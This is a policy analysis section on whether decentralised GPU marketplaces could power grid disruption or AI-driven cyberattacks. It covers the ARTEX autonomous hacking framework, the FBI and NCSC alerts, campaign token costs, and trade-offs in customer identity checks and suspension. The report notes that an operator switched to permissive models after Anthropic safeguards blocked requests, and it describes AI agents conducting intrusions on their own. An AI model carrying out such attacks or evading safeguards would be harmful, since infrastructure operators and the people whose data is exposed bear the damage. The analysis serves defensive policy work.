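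Grid rules are only starting to cover these loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, sets out seven actions for grid companies. The actions include modelling how data centres behave during faults, installing recorders and setting up direct communication with the centres' operators. The companies must report their progress, but the actions aren't mandatory.

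In July the US energy regulator ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. PJM expects requirements for staying connected during disturbances to follow in 2027. NERC's proposed category for computing loads starts at 20 MW per facility, equal to a 200-watt swing on each of about 100,000 GPUs. Marketplace providers with a few machines at home would fall far below that threshold, even if one party controlled thousands of those machines.

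## Whether distributed compute could power cyberattacks on infrastructure

An attacker might need only a few GPUs to break into the computers that run a power grid, fewer than it would take to disturb the grid electrically. In autumn 2026 British and American agencies warned that AI-run break-ins were increasing, including at organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. The attackers plainly had enough computing power, but there is little sign that they got it from decentralised networks.

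### What GPUs add to an attack

Flooding a service with traffic until it fails requires network bandwidth. A thousand home computers that can each send 100 megabits per second can together send 100 gigabits per second, with or without GPUs. Hijacked routers and cameras work just as well, and the attacker doesn't have to rent them.

GPUs are more useful for guessing passwords from a stolen file of hashes. A well-run service stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself, so a thief has to hash one guess after another until a result matches. If each character in a password is chosen at random from 95 possibilities, each extra character multiplies the work by 95. Renting a hundred times as many GPUs therefore lets the thief crack passwords only about one character longer in the same time. GPUs don't help much against a live login page that blocks repeated wrong guesses.

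AI models need GPUs for as long as they are running. If an attacker uses a model on its provider's servers, the provider can refuse requests, keep records and close the account. An attacker with access to GPUs can avoid these controls by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't see what that copy is doing or switch it off, so the owner of the GPUs may be the only outsider who can. On a compute marketplace, that owner may be an individual with one gaming card who doesn't know what the customer is doing.

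### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that give an AI model a goal and the tools to pursue it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to companies' hosted models.

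The framework attracting the most attention is ARTEX, which a pseudonymous developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the operator has little to do after giving ARTEX a target and an objective. One AI agent breaks the objective into tasks, and others carry them out with security tools and record what they find.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, issued on 13 November 2026, lists energy and healthcare among the targeted sectors. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

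A second alert, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. It describes campaigns since at least October across several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI didn't identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. An executive order requires the FBI to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

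"Critical infrastructure" is a broad category, and these alerts mostly concern break-ins and stolen data. They are good evidence that attackers are reaching important organisations, but not that anyone has used AI to cut off electricity or water. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

According to Martin, the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI mainly makes it quicker and cheaper to find organisations that haven't followed that practice.

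### Whether compute limited the attackers

ARTEX sends requests to outside model providers rather than containing an AI model itself, so the machine running it doesn't need a GPU. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the program. Ten of these systems had their full databases open, which let the security company see the operators' instructions and the models they used.

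Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that models from the Chinese DeepSeek Flash family appeared most often on the ten systems, while American models appeared on three. Check Point saw safeguards block requests only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

Antipov (2026), in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*, gives Check Point's figures for three campaigns:

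| Target | Length | Model use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services selling certificates for signing iPhone apps | Two weeks | 36 billion tokens, costing $700–1,500 | More than 300 certificates stolen, of which three were usable |
| Cryptocurrency services | Four days | 167.5 million tokens | No money stolen |
| Sites selling hacked game accounts | Five days | $180–360 | More than 190,000 sets of login details found, about 6,000 of them probably working |

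Compute doesn't seem to have limited any of these campaigns. In the cryptocurrency campaign, agents pursued 292 objectives and exchanged 400,791 messages without further prompting, but some of them mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. More copies of the same model would probably have repeated that mistake, though a better model might have avoided it.

On these figures, such a campaign might also need little hardware. At 1,600 tokens per second, the fastest single-card rate in Lin and Zhang's example, 36 billion tokens would take 6,250 GPU-hours. That is about 19 cards running for two weeks, or less than a tenth of the GPUs available on Akash in May 2026. The cryptocurrency campaign would have used less than a third of one card's capacity. These estimates are rough, because a larger model would need more hardware, but a GPU can process input text much faster than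 it generates output.

A marketplace too small to disturb a grid could therefore still support a serious hacking campaign. But at the rental prices Ji and colleagues found ($0.39 to $2.99 per hour), 6,250 GPU-hours would cost about $2,400 to $18,700, while the attacker paid at most $1,500 for hosted models.

### No documented case on a decentralised network

No public account of these campaigns appears to identify a decentralised compute network as the source of their computing power. The machines that investigators describe are ordinary ones. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 exposed ARTEX control panels, many of them on rented hosting. Cisco Talos describes another framework, Hephaestus, that an operator can install on a rented server with a single script. Hephaestus uses outside services for much of its work, including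 cracking password hashes.

This is only weak evidence that attackers avoid compute marketplaces, because ten operators who left their databases open are probably not typical of more careful operators. An attacker running an open-weight model on rented GPUs would also leave no records with a model company, so investigators would have fewer ways to discover this use.

Still, attackers have several alternatives, and most of them are easier to use:

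| Source of AI computing | Why an attacker might choose it | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive hosted model | Cheap and ready to use | The model's provider |
| Resold model access | Strong models without an account in the attacker's name | The model's provider, if it spots the reselling |
| Stolen cloud account | The victim pays | The victim or the cloud company |
| Ordinary GPU rental | Reliable machines for an open-weight model | The rental company |
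| Compute marketplace | May require no proof of identity | Each provider, and sometimes a central operator |

Intruders can already use GPUs without paying for them, as ShadowRay 2.0 showed. The FBI also says attackers have started new machines inside victims' cloud accounts, though it describes this as a way to gain more access rather than computing power.

Marketplaces would matter more if these alternatives became harder to use. If the permissive model providers started refusing hacking requests, for example, running an open-weight model on strangers' GPUs would be an obvious substitute. The current lack of cases offers little reassurance that attackers wouldn't then turn to marketplaces.

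The attempt to withdraw ARTEX shows how hard it is to stop people from copying a program. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers counted 8,427 exposed control panels between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Many belonged to legitimate testers, and the count includes some panels twice because they changed address, but the removal didn't stop the program from spreading. Nobody can copy a GPU for free, so cutting off access to GPUs could have a more lasting effect.

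### What a marketplace can do about dangerous customers

Most of the available defences help somewhat against careless attackers, but they also cost honest customers money, time or privacy.

A marketplace can ask for identity documents before renting out a machine. This makes it harder for someone to return under a new name and gives investigators a lead. It also excludes people without acceptable documents and creates a store of personal data that somebody could steal. An attacker can use a stolen identity or pay someone else to open the account.

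Deposits do little to deter a customer who stands to gain a lot from one attack, just as they do little to deter a provider who wants one particular answer to be wrong. If an attack is worth $10,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $100,000 to deter the customer, which would exclude almost everyone else.

A provider can restrict which internet addresses a rented machine may contact. This would prevent many direct attacks from the machine, but also some legitimate work, such as collecting web pages. It wouldn't stop an attacker who runs only the AI model on the rented machine and sends the attack from a cheap server elsewhere, because the rented machine never contacts the victim.

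Malicious work is even harder to recognise, because security testers legitimately use the same programs. Suppose 10 of a network's 10,000 customers are attackers, and a detector catches 90% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It will flag 9 attackers and about 100 honest customers, so if the network suspended everyone flagged, more than 90% of the suspended customers would be honest.

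A marketplace can record which account used which machine, when, and how it paid, without storing the contents of the job. The FBI warns that cloud platforms may reassign an attacker's internet address to a harmless service, so accurate times help investigators identify the right customer. Recording the contents would give investigators much more information, but it would greatly reduce customers' privacy. Providers couldn't record the contents on machines that use confidential computing.

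**Suspension.** Some attacks are over in less than three hours, so a human review may finish too late. The FBI advises potential victims to isolate affected systems automatically and let staff review the decision afterwards. A marketplace could pause suspicious jobs in the same way, but with the detector above, it would interrupt about 100 honest customers to stop nine attackers. Without identity checks, those nine could return as soon as they created new accounts.

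### Identity rules in the US and the EU

Neither the US nor the EU appears to have a general rule requiring every compute provider to identify every customer. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identities of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

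The proposal also included reports on foreign customers training powerful AI models. That part depended on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. American companies must still obey sanctions and export controls, which gives them a reason to screen some customers even without a general identity rule.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for cloud providers, requires them to manage their own security risks and report serious incidents, but not to check every customer's identity. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who supply or use AI systems, so renting out a GPU doesn't by itself create a duty to identify the customer.

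EU rules for cryptocurrency businesses are stricter. Exchanges have to identify their customers, and a ban on anonymous accounts at such businesses will apply from July 2027. Investigators may therefore be able to trace a marketplace payment back to an exchange that has identified the buyer. This is much harder if the coins have changed hands several times.

Any rule also needs someone who can comply with it. A company such as io.net can check documents because it operates the platform. A marketplace made up mostly of open-source software and independent providers may have no such operator, so a government would have to put the duty on each provider or on the businesses that run the marketplace's websites and payment services. Someone renting out one card probably could not afford to do the checks alone.

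### The case for permissionless access

A permissionless network lets anyone join without an operator's approval. Its supporters can point to customers a cloud company has turned away, people without the right documents, and researchers whose work a government dislikes. If one company can refuse all of these people, they have good reason to want a network that is open to anyone.

Identity checks also burden every honest customer, while a criminal can get around them with a stolen identity or use one of the other sources in the table. If excluding attackers from compute marketplaces only sends them to a cheaper hosted model, honest users lose privacy with very little security benefit.

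Any supplier could excuse inaction by saying that attackers would go elsewhere, but if every supplier did so, nobody would act. Making several sources of compute a little harder to use could raise an attacker's costs and give organisations more time to fix their weaknesses. The approval of a network's customers and providers also isn't enough to justify its rules, because the people harmed by an attack never agreed to them.

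A compromise would be to check identities only for large jobs. This works reasonably well against someone who needs thousands of GPUs, for example to train a large model or create a big swing in power demand. It works poorly against the campaigns Check Point found, one of which used the equivalent of less than one GPU, while the largest might have needed about 19. A threshold low enough to catch those attackers would also catch many hobbyists and small research groups.

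For now, the argument against universal identity checks is fairly strong, because attackers don't seem to depend on compute marketplaces and basic security would prevent most of the damage. The argument would weaken if investigators found attackers moving to these marketplaces after other suppliers had cut them off.

### Who controls the power to suspend

Anyone who can suspend dangerous customers can also use that power against customers they find inconvenient. An actor that captured the network could label a competitor's jobs as attacks, or exclude customers who voted against it. A government could order the operator to suspend a group of users, and anyone who stole the operator's key could suspend everyone. Detailed logs would make this abuse easier because they show who uses the network and for what.

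Letting each provider decide whom to serve avoids central control over access, but it makes exclusion unreliable. Suppose a network has 60 providers, about as many as Akash, and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing a dangerous customer. The chance that all 60 refuse is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the customer has about a 95% chance of finding a machine. A shared blocklist would make exclusion more reliable, but it would give its editor much of the power that the network was designed to avoid.

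A network can limit the power of whoever edits its blocklist. It could make every suspension expire after 48 hours unless independent reviewers renewed it, publish the reason for each suspension, and always refund the customer's unspent money. It could also let providers choose between blocklists from different organisations, so that an actor who captured one list would affect only the providers who used it.

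Limiting how quickly an operator can suspend accounts would reduce abuse by anyone who captured the network, but it would also slow the response to a real attack. At ten suspensions a day, a captor would need 100 days to exclude 1,000 honest customers, and a legitimate operator would need just as long to remove an attacker with 1,000 accounts. A higher limit for emergencies would help if several independent parties had to approve it, but each extra approval takes time, and an attack may last less than three hours. The limits also need protection from anyone with a root key, who could otherwise remove them and then suspend accounts without restriction.
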